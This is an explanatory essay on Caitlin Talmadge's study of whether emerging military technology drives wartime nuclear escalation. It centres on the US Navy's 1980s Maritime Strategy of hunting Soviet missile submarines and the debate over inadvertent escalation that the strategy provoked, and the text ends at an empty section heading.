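# Caitlin Talmadge on the Cold War Maritime Strategy, emerging technology and wartime nuclear escalation

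## What was the Maritime Strategy, and why did it target Soviet missile submarines?

In *Emerging technology and intra-war escalation risks* (2019), the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge uses three Cold War cases to examine whether new military technologies make an ongoing war more likely to escalate. The US Navy's Maritime Strategy of the 1980s is relevant because it was a plan for global war with the Soviet Union that included using conventional weapons to hunt the submarines that carried Soviet nuclear missiles. American advantages in quiet submarines and underwater listening made such a hunt conceivable, but Talmadge concludes that technology is sometimes necessary for escalation and rarely sufficient.

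### Missile submarines and their hunters

A second-strike force is a set of nuclear weapons that can survive an enemy's first attack and retaliate. An enemy who knows that such a force exists gains little by striking first. The other side can map missile silos and airfields in advance, but a nuclear-powered submarine carrying nuclear ballistic missiles, or SSBN, can stay submerged for weeks without anyone outside it knowing where it is. Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, the Soviet Navy's commander, rated SSBNs above land-based launchers as a deterrent for this reason, as Hattendorf (2003) notes in *The Evolution of the U.S. Navy's Maritime Strategy, 1977–1986*, a history that the U.S. Navy commissioned and at first kept secret.

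Anti-submarine warfare (ASW) means finding, tracking and sinking submarines, and "strategic" ASW targets SSBNs. The best hunter is usually a nuclear-powered attack submarine, or SSN. It relies mainly on passive sonar, which uses underwater microphones to pick up the noise of another vessel's machinery and propeller. Unlike active sonar, which sends out a pulse and waits for the echo, passive sonar does not reveal the hunter. But a single passive reading shows only the direction of a sound, so the hunter has to maneuver and compare several readings to work out the other vessel's distance and course. When two submarines listen for each other, the quieter one tends to hear the other first and can then follow it unnoticed or fire first.

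American submariners held that advantage for most of the Cold War. They took up ASW as a new mission in 1949 and spent two decades refining it with Navy laboratories, according to Hanley's *Creating the 1980s Maritime Strategy and Implications for Today* (2014). Early Soviet SSBNs made the mission easier because their short-range missiles forced them out into the Atlantic to reach American targets.

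That changed in 1973, when the first Delta-class submarine entered service with the SS-N-8, the Soviet Navy's first missile of intercontinental range. A Delta could hit the United States from Arctic waters close to home. The Soviet Navy could therefore keep its SSBNs in bastions, defended sea areas near its own coasts, chiefly the Barents Sea in the north and the Sea of Okhotsk in the Pacific. An attacker would have to enter these areas to sink a Delta. In 1977 James McConnell, an analyst of Soviet naval writing, pictured them as ringed with mines and fixed listening systems and patrolled by ships, aircraft and submarines.

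### How American analysts came to see the bastions

Most US naval officers in the 1970s expected that in a war, Soviet submarines would enter the Atlantic in large numbers to sink shipping bound for Europe, as German submarines had done in the Second World War. Two worldwide Soviet exercises, in 1970 and 1975, seemed to support this view.

Much evidence already pointed the other way. Many Soviet submarine classes had room for few torpedoes, their crews did not train against defended convoys, and only a small part of the fleet routinely sailed beyond home waters. Dismukes (2020) sets out this record in *The Return of Great-Power Competition*. He helped make the argument himself as an analyst at the Center for Naval Analyses (CNA), a research organization working for the Navy, where he directed the group on the subject from 1974 to 1989. He and his colleagues read Soviet military journals,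 including eleven articles published under Gorshkov's name in 1972 and 1973. From those articles they inferred that the Soviet Union meant to hold its SSBNs back during a conventional war, and even during the first nuclear strikes, as a reserve for retaliation or bargaining, and that the rest of the fleet would guard them. The analysts admitted that Gorshkov never wrote this outright.

Naval intelligence officers were unpersuaded. In 1977 McConnell submitted a draft chapter on the withholding of SSBNs. A review group checked his references, reported misquotation and exaggeration, and had the argument cut. The two sides disagreed partly because CNA analysts studied Soviet theory, which might not become practice, while intelligence officers watched exercises, which showed what the fleet already did. Captain William Manthorpe, one of those officers, later concluded that analysis based on theory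 risks being wrong and analysis based on exercises is bound to be late.

American assessments of Soviet naval plans began to change in 1980 and early 1981. No worldwide exercise took place in 1980, and new secret sources began to reveal how Soviet commanders planned to use their ships. When intelligence officers briefed Admiral Thomas Hayward, the Chief of Naval Operations, in August 1981, he did not believe that the Soviets could operate their navy that way. His deputy, Admiral William Small, took up the analysis and pushed it through a panel of senior admirals. By November 1981 analysts across the intelligence agencies agreed that cutting Atlantic shipping was a secondary Soviet task, and a National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' joint judgment, followed in late 1982. According to findings Hanley quotes, the Soviets would at first commit virtually all the major surface warships and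 combat aircraft of their Northern and Pacific Fleets, and about three-quarters of the available attack submarines, to waters within roughly 2,000 kilometers of Soviet territory. Their primary tasks there included protecting SSBNs and defending the homeland from Western carriers and missile submarines.

Dismukes thinks it nearly certain that the bastions were working from 1973, which would mean that the Navy spent about eight years planning for the wrong war. Dismukes has a stake in the question, but Richard Haver, a former deputy director of naval intelligence, conceded in 2007 that the CNA analysts had been right and that "the system ignored them." The evidence for the 1973 date is weaker, because it rests on the arrival of the missile and on the assumption that Soviet planners would have provided for its defense at once. Hattendorf reports that intelligence from the winter of 1980–81 showed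 the fleet in an early stage of adopting the idea. On either account, the bastions existed by the time American officers began to plan against them.

### From secret briefings to a public strategy

Hayward had meanwhile set up a Strategic Studies Group at the Naval War College. Its first members, six naval officers and two Marines, assembled in August 1981 and had direct access to him and to the new intelligence. They were to work out how the Navy would fight the Soviet Union with the ships it had.

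The group proposed sending forces into the Norwegian Sea and beyond at the very start of a war. American submarines and patrol aircraft would hurry to their stations. Radar aircraft would locate the fifteen or so Northern Fleet ships that carried anti-aircraft missiles and pass their positions by data link to the SSNs, which would sink them within days. Patrol aircraft could then fly over the approaches to the bastions and attack Soviet submarines. The group wanted aircraft and helicopters to do much of the shooting because American submarines, though the quietest in the world, had the noisiest torpedoes, so an SSN that fired invited immediate return fire. An SSN also had to withdraw and reload once it had emptied its tubes. According to Hanley, hunting as a team could sink SSBNs fast enough to change the nuclear balance within days.

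In Washington, Small's panel ran its own secret war games on the anti-SSBN campaign in April 1982, October 1982 and February 1983. Separately, Small complained that the Navy was buying ships without a clear idea of how it would use them, and in August 1982 he asked for a strategy statement to guide the budget. Two mid-ranking officers, Stanley Weeks and Spencer Johnson, drafted a classified briefing in three weeks by piecing together the regional commanders' plans. They found that the plans together required 22 carrier battle groups, but the Navy had fewer than 13. The Secretary of the Navy, John Lehman, heard the briefing on 4 November 1982 and adopted it enthusiastically. It also suited his campaign for a 600-ship fleet, whose targets included 15 carrier battle groups and 100 SSNs (Hattendorf and Swartz, 2008, *U.S. Naval Strategy in the 1980s*).

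The strategy divided a war into phases. In a crisis, naval forces would move early into waters the Soviets expected to control, to try to deter an attack. Once fighting began, they would try to take control of those waters, and then carry the war to the edges of the Soviet homeland.

Navy officers disagreed about how large a part the SSBN hunt should play in the strategy. By 1982, doubters had made sure that it would be one option and not the main purpose. When a fuller briefing circulated in 1983, Rear Admiral Clyde Bell complained that it "waffled" and wanted offensive ASW at its center. Captain Linton Brooks, who had worked on the anti-SSBN studies, worried that the strategy might lead to escalation and told colleagues that a strategy was bankrupt if it could not survive a shift to nuclear use. Three senior admirals agreed that the briefing should neither discuss anti-SSBN operations explicitly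 nor disavow them. The Chief of Naval Operations, now Admiral James Watkins, signed the classified document in May 1984 and a revision in November 1985. The officer in charge of the revision had intended to include the SSBN hunt explicitly.

So for some time, the document most officers saw was vaguer than the planning behind it. While the briefing left out the anti-SSBN strategy, Small was meeting weekly with two colleagues to develop it, and fleet staffs were setting up small cells of people cleared to see the intelligence. In the Atlantic, the rewriting of war plans began with the submarine force.

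Watkins published an unclassified version in January 1986 in the US Naval Institute's journal *Proceedings*. In Dismukes's summary, it gave the Navy a mission of "war termination". By attacking the bastions and putting the Soviet nuclear reserve at risk, the Navy might gain leverage over Soviet leaders before either side used nuclear weapons. Publication was partly a message to those leaders, since Hattendorf and Swartz list managing Soviet perceptions among the strategy's later purposes. The message can hardly have surprised them, because American naval chiefs had been hinting publicly at attacks on SSBNs since 1970.

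In *The Maritime Strategy Question and Answer Book*, an undated guide for answering critics, the Navy conceded that the Joint Chiefs of Staff had not formally approved the strategy and that it was not a detailed war plan. In a war, the President and the regional commanders would have decided what to do. The record shows that the Navy prepared seriously to attack SSBNs, but we don't know whether a president would have allowed it.

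### The Navy's reasons

The guide states plainly that the strategy called for aggressive ASW against all Soviet submarines, including SSBNs. The first reason it gives is the protection of Atlantic shipping. A Soviet warship guarding a bastion cannot attack a convoy, so a threat to the bastions would keep the Soviet fleet busy near home. Critics asked why anyone should go north to pin down a fleet that already planned to stay there. The Navy replied that the fleet would stay only while it felt threatened, and that submarines could leave Soviet home waters in large numbers if the United States treated those waters as a sanctuary. This is the strongest of the Navy's arguments because it requires only a believable threat and could work even if no SSBN were sunk.

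The campaign had to do more to shift the nuclear balance. Soviet planners judged their prospects by what they called the correlation of forces, a comparison of the two sides' overall strength. Every SSBN lost would weaken the Soviet nuclear force, while American carriers and ships armed with Tomahawk cruise missiles would strengthen the American one as they moved into position around the Soviet Union. The Soviets could not sink American SSBNs in return because they lacked the means to find them. The Navy argued that as the balance shifted against them, Soviet leaders would see less and less to gain from using nuclear weapons, and the United States would have achieved this without using any of its own.

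Threatening the Soviet reserve of submarine-based missiles was also meant to help end the war. CNA analysts had proposed this in 1980, when Dismukes told the Navy in a briefing that a threat to the reserve would deprive the Soviet Union of its perceived need "to answer last in the war." Even if its army had overrun Western Europe, the Soviet Union would be in a much weaker position at the peace talks if it was losing those missiles. The Strategic Studies Group expected Soviet leaders to seek terms once they had lost a significant share of their SSBNs, but thought they might not if they believed that the Communist Party's hold on the country was in serious danger. This was a large exception, because the plan also envisaged strikes on the Soviet homeland, which could make Soviet leaders believe just that.

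Hattendorf reports that in the Navy's own Global War Games at Newport between 1984 and 1986, attacks on SSBNs did not bring the Soviet side to terms as the planners had hoped. Players found more leverage in massed carrier forces that the Soviets could not attack at acceptable risk without nuclear weapons. Games are weak evidence about what a Soviet Politburo would have done, but the planners had no better evidence that attacking SSBNs would work.

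The obvious objection was that the Soviet Union might use its nuclear reserve if the ballistic missile submarines (SSBNs) carrying it were being sunk, a danger that the political scientist Barry Posen had pressed in public debate. In *The Maritime Strategy Question and Answer Book* the Navy answered that escalation "would serve no useful Soviet purpose" and that Soviet doctrine itself called for conventional attacks on nuclear forces. It added that SSBN losses would be gradual, and so unlikely to look like preparation for an American first strike. That last argument conflicted with the reasoning of the Navy's own Strategic Studies Group, whose members had written that slow losses would not affect Soviet calculations at all, because the Soviets already expected to lose some SSBNs. They thought only a high rate of sinking would change Soviet minds.

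## How could a conventional submarine hunt have led to nuclear use?

The Navy's planners wanted Soviet leaders to notice that they were losing SSBNs. Barry Posen of MIT asked how those leaders would interpret the losses. In *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (Posen, 1982), he warned that a large conventional war could drive decision-makers toward choices they neither intended nor wanted. The article covered NATO's northern flank, the region around Norway and the Soviet bases on the Kola Peninsula, and appeared more than three years before the Navy published its strategy. His 1991 book, *Inadvertent Escalation*, extended the argument to air and land warfare.

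Inadvertent escalation occurs when a deliberate military operation provokes the enemy to escalate, though the attacker neither intended nor foresaw this. It differs from an accident, such as a false alarm, and from a decision to start a nuclear war. Posen thought ordinary conventional fighting could lead to it.

### Posen's argument

The argument starts with a war in Europe that is still conventional. American attack submarines enter the Barents Sea and begin sinking Soviet submarines. They sink some ballistic missile submarines, either because they are hunting for them or because they come across one while hunting for other submarines.

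Moscow would then have had to judge why the US Navy was sinking its submarines. The losses would have looked much the same whether the aim was to keep the Soviet fleet busy, gain leverage for peace talks or prepare a nuclear strike on Soviet missile silos and bomber bases. An attacker preparing such a strike would have had good reason to begin with the SSBNs, since they were the hardest part of the Soviet force to destroy with missiles. Posen told Filipoff in *Barry Posen on Risking Escalation and Scrutinizing Plans* that sinking them turned the conventional phase of the war into "the first phase of a counterforce nuclear attack", meaning an attack on the enemy's nuclear forces.

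Soviet leaders who read the losses this way might use a few nuclear weapons to warn the United States to back off, or strike American missiles and bombers before losing any more of their own force. Looking back in the interview, Posen stressed the warning. Dismukes (1987), in *Strategic ASW And The Conventional Defense Of Europe*, took the danger of the larger strike from Posen's 1982 article. Dismukes found similar fears in a 1986 article by another political scientist, John Mearsheimer, who expected the Soviets to feel "significant pressure" to restore the nuclear balance by attacking American nuclear forces. Mearsheimer also thought they might use nuclear weapons on a small scale, at sea to protect their submarines or on land to show how seriously they took the losses.

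Posen traced the danger to three features of conventional war. One is the security dilemma, in which steps one side takes to protect itself make the other less safe. Even if the Navy sank submarines off the Kola Peninsula purely to protect Atlantic convoys, the Soviet Union would still lose part of its second-strike force. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies' *Pathways to Disaster* (2023), a report on Russia's war against Ukraine, puts the security dilemma first among its general mechanisms of inadvertent nuclear escalation.

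The fog of war, the lack of reliable information in combat, makes a misreading harder to correct. A submarine that fails to report may have sunk, its radio may have broken, or its captain may be keeping quiet because an American submarine is near. Soviet staff officers would have had to guess how many SSBNs they had left and why they had lost the others. Officials in Washington might not have known that an American torpedo had hit an SSBN.

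The remaining source of danger Posen identified is offensive doctrine. Armed forces tend to prefer attack because it lets them choose the time and place of battle, and he believed the US Navy was too invested in its offensive to hold back. He also feared that the Navy would want to start early. An SSN can find an SSBN much more easily by following it out of port than by searching for it later, so admirals might ask to send SSNs into the Barents Sea during a crisis, before any fighting. Posen thought this could speed up the crisis and cause an unnecessary war. His fear had some basis, since the Maritime Strategy called for moving forces forward early in a crisis.

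### How slow losses add up: an invented example

Even a slow hunt can endanger a second-strike force. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has ten SSBNs at sea, each with an independent 10% chance of being sunk on any given day. The chance of losing all ten in one day is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion, which is too low for any sane government to plan a disarming strike around.

But the country loses an average of one boat on the first day, and the losses continue. On average, about 4.8 boats are left after a week and about 2.3 after 14 days (10 × 0.9^14). So sensors far too weak for a disarming strike can still erode a deterrent over the course of a war.

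The owner would probably still have at least one boat after those two weeks, since the chance of losing all ten is only about 7%. Even one could do terrible damage. Tritten (1988), in *Withholding & Attacking SSBNs*, estimated that a single American Ohio-class submarine carried perhaps 192 warheads. Whether two or three boats are enough depends on what their owner wants them to do and whether it is confident they will survive another week.

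The result depends heavily on the daily loss rate. At 2% instead of 10%, about 7.5 of the ten boats would survive two weeks. Nobody knows what the rate in the Barents Sea would have been, and it is unlikely to have stayed constant. Losses might slow as the hunters used up torpedoes and lost boats of their own, or come in clusters if the hunters found a patrol route that several SSBNs shared. Dismukes noted in 1987 that past anti-submarine campaigns had been slow, with many more weapons fired than submarines sunk, and he expected the threat to Soviet SSBNs to unfold over at least tens of days.

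A February 1987 article published by the U.S. Naval Institute argued that because China, France and Britain had so few ballistic missile submarines, they had more to fear from strategic anti-submarine warfare than the superpowers did.

### Would Moscow have waited?

The Navy's defenders found the slowness of the hunt reassuring. Ambassador Linton Brooks, who had publicly defended the strategy in 1986, argued in 1993 that critics had wrongly applied to submarines a fear that made sense for land-based missiles. An attack on missile silos can destroy most of a force within minutes, so a government that expects one may feel it has to "use or lose" its missiles. But SSBNs would be sunk one at a time over days or weeks. Brooks called this "erosion, not catastrophe", and thought no single loss would be grave enough to justify a nuclear strike.

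The invented example supports Brooks up to a point, since no single day's losses look like a missile attack. But after a week of slow losses, Soviet leaders could have estimated when their reserve would become too small to matter, which would have given them a reason to act before then. Brooks was also arguing that a full strategic strike was unlikely, whereas Posen worried about a warning shot, a much smaller step that leaders might still take even with plenty of time.

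*The Maritime Strategy Question and Answer Book* gave the Navy's reasons for doubting that the Soviets would respond with nuclear weapons at sea. The Soviet central leadership would make the decision, and it cared more about the land war in Europe than about the war at sea. The United States and its allies reserved the right to answer a nuclear attack at sea with nuclear attacks on land. Soviet nuclear use at sea might also make NATO more willing to use nuclear weapons in Europe, which could deny the Soviets a conventional victory there. This argument is persuasive as long as the Soviet army is winning. If the army were losing or had stalled, Soviet leaders would have had less reason to keep the war conventional.

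Dismukes examined the Soviet options in more detail. The Soviets could use nuclear weapons against the American SSNs, but in a crowded bastion they would risk destroying their own submarines. Using them elsewhere as a signal would give NATO a reason to go nuclear just when the Soviets were winning on land. They could fire their remaining submarine missiles, but these would be too few to stop American retaliation. If they also fired their land-based missiles at American nuclear forces, they would have nothing left to protect Soviet cities, while attacking American cities would be suicidal. They could also ignore the losses and fight on, which Dismukes admitted was a real possibility, but he thought they might well prefer a ceasefire, provided the West asked only for a return to the prewar borders.

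Dismukes accepted that if the West tried to change the Soviet system of government, Soviet threats to use nuclear weapons would become believable. He also assumed that leaders would have reasonable information about events, be able to think rationally and remain in control of their forces. He thought Moscow was very unlikely to let submarine captains fire when they were about to be sunk, and he left that case out of his assessment. Posen argued that in the fog of war leaders may not have reasonable information. So Dismukes makes a good case that a well-informed Soviet leadership had little to gain from nuclear use, but he tells us much less about a frightened and badly informed one.

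Dismukes also argued that hunting SSBNs was better than resorting to nuclear weapons early. NATO expected to be losing the conventional war, and its supreme commander, General Bernard Rogers, had said he would very likely have to ask for permission to use them early. The U.S. Naval Institute article acknowledged that some conventional operations might themselves set off a nuclear war, but suggested that risky actions could be the better choice if escalation was "inevitable" anyway. That assumption is dangerous because a government that wrongly believes nuclear war is inevitable may help to cause it.

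Dismukes saw that the hunt's potential benefits and its dangers both depended on how much Soviet leaders valued their SSBNs. If they valued them little, sinking the submarines would bring neither leverage nor much risk of escalation. Brooks described the SSBNs as "very much an afterthought" in a Soviet nuclear force built around land-based missiles. If he was right, the hunt was less dangerous, but the Navy also had much less reason to expect it to help end the war.

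### Evidence about Soviet thinking

No war tested either side's predictions. Posen told Filipoff that he knew of no deep study of the Soviet archives that would settle whether the Navy's threat had helped deter an attack. He said of the escalation he feared, "Fortunately we never ran the experiment." The remaining evidence is indirect and comes from Soviet writings, American statements and one missile test.

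Soviet military writers openly said that they aimed to destroy Western SSBNs in wartime, and Tritten found no sign in their work that they feared a nuclear response from NATO. This gives some support to the Navy's claim that Soviet officers regarded such attacks as a normal part of conventional war. But the evidence is about how they expected NATO to react to losing submarines, and they might have felt differently about losing their own.

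Tritten also doubted that the Soviets planned to hold submarine missiles back once a war had gone nuclear. He thought the evidence for such a reserve was thin, while Soviet writings described nuclear war as global and massive from the start. If he was right, a limited warning shot was less likely than Posen feared, but any Soviet use of nuclear weapons would have been far more destructive.

Soviet leaders probably expected their SSBNs to come under attack. The Center for Naval Analyses' *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985* (1986) concluded that American statements would have led any reasonable analyst to expect it. Posen agrees that the Soviets knew what the US Navy was going to do, and says they probably had good intelligence from the Walker spy ring, which sold them American naval secrets. This weakens one step in his argument, because leaders who expect a naval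 campaign are less likely to mistake it for the start of a disarming strike, but they would still fear losing the submarines.

On 6 August 1991, at the very end of the Cold War, a Delta IV submarine of the Northern Fleet reportedly fired all 16 of its missiles from under water in less than four minutes. In *Brad Dismukes on the Soviet Navy and Attacking Ballistic Missile Nuclear Submarines*, an interview with Filipoff, Dismukes interpreted the test as a message that a submarine under attack could launch its missiles before it sank. The test does not show that any captain had permission to do so, but it does show that the Soviet Navy had the means to carry out the "use or lose" launch that Dismukes had thought so unlikely in 1987.

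Dismukes now opposes strategic ASW against Russia. In his 2020 article he wrote that success would be worse than failure, because it would almost certainly lead Russia to use nuclear anti-submarine weapons, and the United States no longer has any of its own to reply with. He still believes that the hunt belonged in the 1980s strategy, when the alternative was for NATO to use nuclear weapons first. His prediction about Russia is hard to reconcile with his view in 1987, when he thought the danger to their own submarines would discourage the Soviets from using such weapons in the bastions. Russian commanders would face the same danger today.

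### The option of sparing the SSBNs

Posen proposed a more cautious plan. NATO would protect Atlantic shipping with convoy escorts and its existing lines of anti-submarine defenses off Norway's North Cape and across the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, and would keep the SSN offensive in reserve. Posen compared "offensive" and "defensive" sea control in a chapter of his 1991 book and modeled barrier defense in an appendix.

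The Navy claimed that threatening the bastions kept Soviet attack submarines at home. Posen replied that the existence of American SSNs already posed that threat, so the Soviets would keep their best submarines near the SSBNs whether or not the Americans attacked. If he was right, the Navy could have gained the plan's main benefit for Atlantic shipping without sinking any SSBNs. It would have given up the chance to shift the nuclear balance during the war, the part of the plan most likely to alarm Moscow.

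The Navy objected that a passive line across the Greenland–Iceland–Britain gap would abandon Norway to Soviet occupation and expose Iceland and Britain to heavy air attack. This is a serious objection to staying south of the gap but a weaker argument for hunting SSBNs, because NATO could have sent ships and aircraft to defend Norway while keeping its submarines out of the bastions. Sending SSNs into the bastions with orders to attack only other SSNs would have been harder to manage, because crews would have had to tell the two kinds of submarine apart in the middle of a fight and could have sunk an SSBN by mistake.

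Another option was to agree on zones closed to anti-submarine forces. The Soviet Union had called for such zones, and Marshal Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, who commanded the joint forces of the former Soviet republics, revived the idea in February 1993. Brooks opposed it, noting that Soviet negotiators had never seriously pursued limits on anti-submarine warfare during nine years of talks on the first START nuclear arms treaty. Each side would also have struggled to verify the other's compliance, because nuclear-powered attack submarines are designed to avoid detection.

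A government could have held the SSNs back only if it knew what its navy planned to do with them. Posen thought civilian leaders who hoped to control escalation should read the operational plans themselves, and said few did so at the time.

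## What does Talmadge conclude about technology's part in escalation?

Posen blamed the danger of the submarine hunt on the Navy's plans and on how Moscow might interpret them. But the Navy could plan such a hunt only because it had quiet submarines and good sonar, so the technology might account for some of the danger. In *Emerging technology and intra-war escalation risks*, Talmadge asks whether new military technology can escalate a war that would otherwise have stayed limited, or whether it mostly helps leaders who already have reasons to escalate. Her evidence mostly supports the second explanation.

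The article appeared in a special issue of the *Journal of Strategic Studies* that Talmadge edited with fellow political scientists Todd Sechser and Neil Narang. They used "emerging" technologies in roughly the sense that Trinkunas and Lin (2026) use it in a later introduction to the subject, to mean militarily useful technologies that armed forces have not yet widely fielded. Many analysts feared that artificial intelligence, cyber weapons, hypersonic missiles and better sensors would set off arms races and tempt states to strike first.

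In their introduction to the book version, *Emerging Technologies and International Stability*, the editors Sechser, Narang and Talmadge thought the alarm about emerging technologies exceeded the evidence. They point out that most inventions change war slowly or not at all. Poison gas was expected to transform the battlefield in the First World War but proved less practical than ordinary explosives, and tanks soon countered the barbed wire and machine guns that had stalled offensives. They also argue that the same technology can have opposite effects in different settings, depending on geography, the balance of power, military strategy and domestic politics.

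Ryan Grauer, a political scientist at the University of Pittsburgh, reviewed the whole issue in *Article Review 137* (2020). He explains that the editors divided strategic stability into three parts: no incentive to race for arms in peacetime, to strike first in a crisis, or to escalate once a war has begun. Talmadge's was the only one of the six main articles to deal directly with escalation during a war.

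### Cause or enabler

Talmadge separates intentional escalation, which a government chooses, from the inadvertent escalation that worried Posen. Either kind can be vertical, meaning the fighting becomes more intense, or horizontal, meaning it spreads to new fronts. South Asian Voices' *The People Behind the Guns*, the fullest published summary of her argument, reports that leaders who want to escalate may look for weapons that let them do it, while in inadvertent escalation technology matters most when it makes leaders believe that whoever strikes first will gain an advantage.

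She then asks whether technology is an independent cause of escalation or an intervening variable, a factor through which some deeper cause works. If it were an independent cause, threats and plans to escalate should appear after a new capability arrives and grow as it improves, and even leaders who wanted restraint should face pressure to escalate. If it were an intervening variable, the political or strategic motive should come first, leaders should seek out or adapt technology to serve it, and the same technology should do much less harm under leaders with different aims.

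The order of events is a good test for intentional escalation but works less well for inadvertent escalation, which by definition no leader wanted. In those cases, it is more useful to ask whether commanders had a safer way to use the capability and chose not to take it.

### The Cold War cases

The clearest of her three cases is MC 48, a strategy document that NATO adopted in 1954. It rested on massive retaliation, the threat to answer even a conventional Soviet attack with a large-scale nuclear attack. NATO's political and military leaders made this threat while the technology for carrying it out was still rudimentary. As the technology improved enough for NATO to carry out the threat, policymakers became more cautious about escalation. Talmadge, quoted in South Asian Voices, writes that "technologies and intentional escalatory threats moved in opposite directions."

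NATO's change of policy in 1967 is strong evidence against the idea that better weapons produce bolder threats. Both sides had far larger arsenals than in 1954, yet NATO replaced massive retaliation with Flexible Response, which Posen told Filipoff was meant to prolong the conventional phase of a war.

MC 48 doesn't rule out an independent effect of technology, though. Soviet nuclear forces were growing too, and threatening to start a nuclear war is much less attractive when the enemy can respond with nuclear weapons. So new weapons may well have made NATO more restrained, regardless of what its leaders wanted.

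According to Grauer, Talmadge found that the technologies in the three cases rarely created incentives to escalate on their own. Political and military leaders had made separate decisions to develop them, and the technologies then sped up pressures that came from politics and strategy. Grauer describes these technologies as nuclear weapons, precision targeting, and the targeting of command and control, meaning the headquarters and communications through which leaders direct their forces. Precision targeting could escalate a war because accurate conventional weapons can destroy nuclear forces that older ones would have missed. Attacks on command and control could do so because a government that loses its communications may fear that it will soon be unable to order a nuclear reply, even if the attacker only meant to disrupt the conventional war.

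Neither Grauer nor South Asian Voices mentions the Maritime Strategy when describing the cases. The strategy comes closest to precision targeting, since the Navy hoped to find and sink individual SSBNs with conventional weapons. The order of events differed from that in MC 48, because American submariners had quieter boats and better sonar long before new intelligence led a few admirals to plan for the bastions.

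By Talmadge's standard, quiet submarines were necessary but not sufficient for the hunt. But they do seem to have led to the strategy to some extent, because it is hard to imagine the Strategic Studies Group proposing to threaten the Soviet nuclear reserve if American submarines had been the noisier ones.

### What the finding says

According to the abstract of *Emerging technology and intra-war escalation risks*, the findings "largely cast doubt" on the idea that emerging technologies are an "independent, primary driver of otherwise avoidable escalation". Technology is more likely an intervening variable, "a sometimes necessary, but rarely sufficient, condition for escalation".

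Technology is "sometimes necessary" for escalation, meaning that some escalation would not occur without it. It is "rarely sufficient" because having the technology seldom leads to escalation unless leaders also have a political or military reason to take the risk.

People who oppose limits on weapons could easily misuse this conclusion. Giving up a capability that is necessary for some path to nuclear war closes that path, even if the path also needs many other conditions. The conclusion does rule out treating a new weapon as dangerous in itself, without asking who means to use it and for what.

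### How much three cases can show

In *Assessing the Role of Emerging Technologies in Wartime Nuclear Escalation Risk*, the abstract of a talk at Stanford University, Talmadge (2023) describes the difficulty of studying the effect of "something that does not yet exist" on "something that almost never happens." Her solution is to look at earlier periods when armed forces introduced new technologies.

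Three cases can refute the claim that technology always drives escalation, but they offer only weak support for the claim that it rarely does. For example, if technology were the main driver in a quarter of all cases, three cases picked at random would include none of these about 42% of the time (0.75³). Talmadge did not pick her cases at random, and she traced who decided what and when, which can reveal more than counting cases. Still, a different choice of cases might have given technology a larger role.

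Talmadge's Cold War evidence about nuclear escalation is also limited to plans, threats and incentives, because the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other and no government used a nuclear weapon in any war of the period. MC 48 shows what NATO's leaders said they would do, but not whether a president would have given the order or how a week of fighting would have affected his judgment.

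The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Emerging Risks and Declining Norms in the Age of Technological Innovation* agrees that politics would almost certainly be the main cause of war between two nuclear-armed states, and that doctrine and technology would be unlikely to start one by themselves. Once the war was under way, however, doctrine and technology "could be pivotal in driving escalation." This is compatible with "sometimes necessary", but it puts more emphasis on what happens after the war begins. Leaders who enter a war for political reasons may find that their enemy's sensors and missiles leave them much less time and fewer safe choices than they had expected.

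The war in Ukraine also raises doubts about whether politics and technology are as separate as Talmadge's framework requires. *False Sense of Supremacy* (2023) argues that emerging technologies gave Russia a mistaken belief in its own superiority. If so, technology helped shape the political decision to go to war instead of merely serving it. One can still call technology an intervening variable because Russia's aims came first, but if Russia would have stayed at peace without its confidence in new weapons, technology helped cause the war.

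### Technologies in combination

Grauer's main methodological complaint is that the special issue's articles mostly examine one technology at a time, while armed forces use many together. He asks, for example, how cyberattacks combined with hypersonic missiles would affect crisis stability, and whether reliable autonomous weapons would make centralized information networks more or less vulnerable.

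Other researchers have found the same gap. Lin-Greenberg (2023), in *Evaluating Escalation*, observes that studies of escalation often compare a single "new" technology with "traditional" forces. Durkalec, Peczeli and Radzinsky (2022), working at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, tried to fill the gap in *Nuclear decisionmaking, complexity and emerging and disruptive technologies*. They followed a regional war through five decisions: whether to make nuclear threats, whether to use a few nuclear weapons, how to respond to limited nuclear use by the enemy, whether to widen the attacks, and whether to fight an all-out nuclear war.

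They concluded that the same combination of technologies could encourage nuclear use at one of these points and restraint at another. Some capabilities would also be gone by the later stages, because the enemy had destroyed them or they worked only once.

The objection has some force against Talmadge, as the Maritime Strategy shows. The Strategic Studies Group's plan needed radar aircraft, data links, SSNs and patrol aircraft to work together, and none of these would have threatened the bastions much alone. A scholar who examined them one by one could have concluded that none would cause escalation and missed their combined threat.

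Durkalec and colleagues do, however, agree with Talmadge on the larger question. They judge that emerging technologies alone are unlikely to determine a nuclear decision, because national leaders rarely decide only on technological grounds. Strategic, legal, moral and emotional considerations may dominate. Studying technologies together would therefore probably give a better estimate of how much they add to the danger, without showing that they are its main cause.

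A technology's effects may also change with time. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that predictions of higher and lower nuclear risk from AI could both be right, at different stages of a particular military use. A cautious government might keep an unproven system away from its nuclear forces, then rely on it too heavily after a few years of good results.

### Does the argument hold in South Asia?

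South Asian Voices tested Talmadge's argument on India and Pakistan and found that it mostly held. In 1999, a year after both countries tested nuclear weapons, Pakistan sent troops across the dividing line in Kashmir into the Kargil area. Both its operational plan and its aim of drawing international attention to Kashmir predated the tests. In 2019, India bombed a target inside Pakistan in response to an attack at Pulwama, although it did not yet have the Rafale fighters whose absence Prime Minister Narendra Modi later said he had felt.

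The 2019 case supports Talmadge well, since India escalated without the technology it wanted. Kargil is more doubtful support. Pakistan had planned the operation before it tested nuclear weapons but carried it out only afterwards, so the weapons may have been a necessary condition, by making its generals feel safe enough to try.

The review also argues that Cold War cases may understate technology's role in the region. India and Pakistan share a contested border where skirmishes are common, they distrust each other deeply, and Pakistan is much weaker. Under these conditions, even a small technological improvement on one side can make the other fear a first strike. The review lists the S-400, a Russian-made air defense system, and the *Arihant*, India's first SSBN, among the Indian systems that could have this effect.

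The *Arihant* is a surprising example because SSBNs are usually considered the most stabilizing nuclear weapons. The worry is presumably that India would feel freer to attack if it were sure it could retaliate. Whether or not Pakistani planners see it that way, the example supports the editors' point that a technology's effect depends on where it is and who faces it. The review still attributes escalation mainly to policy and strategy, so it differs from Talmadge on how much weight technology deserves.

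### Kroenig's alternative

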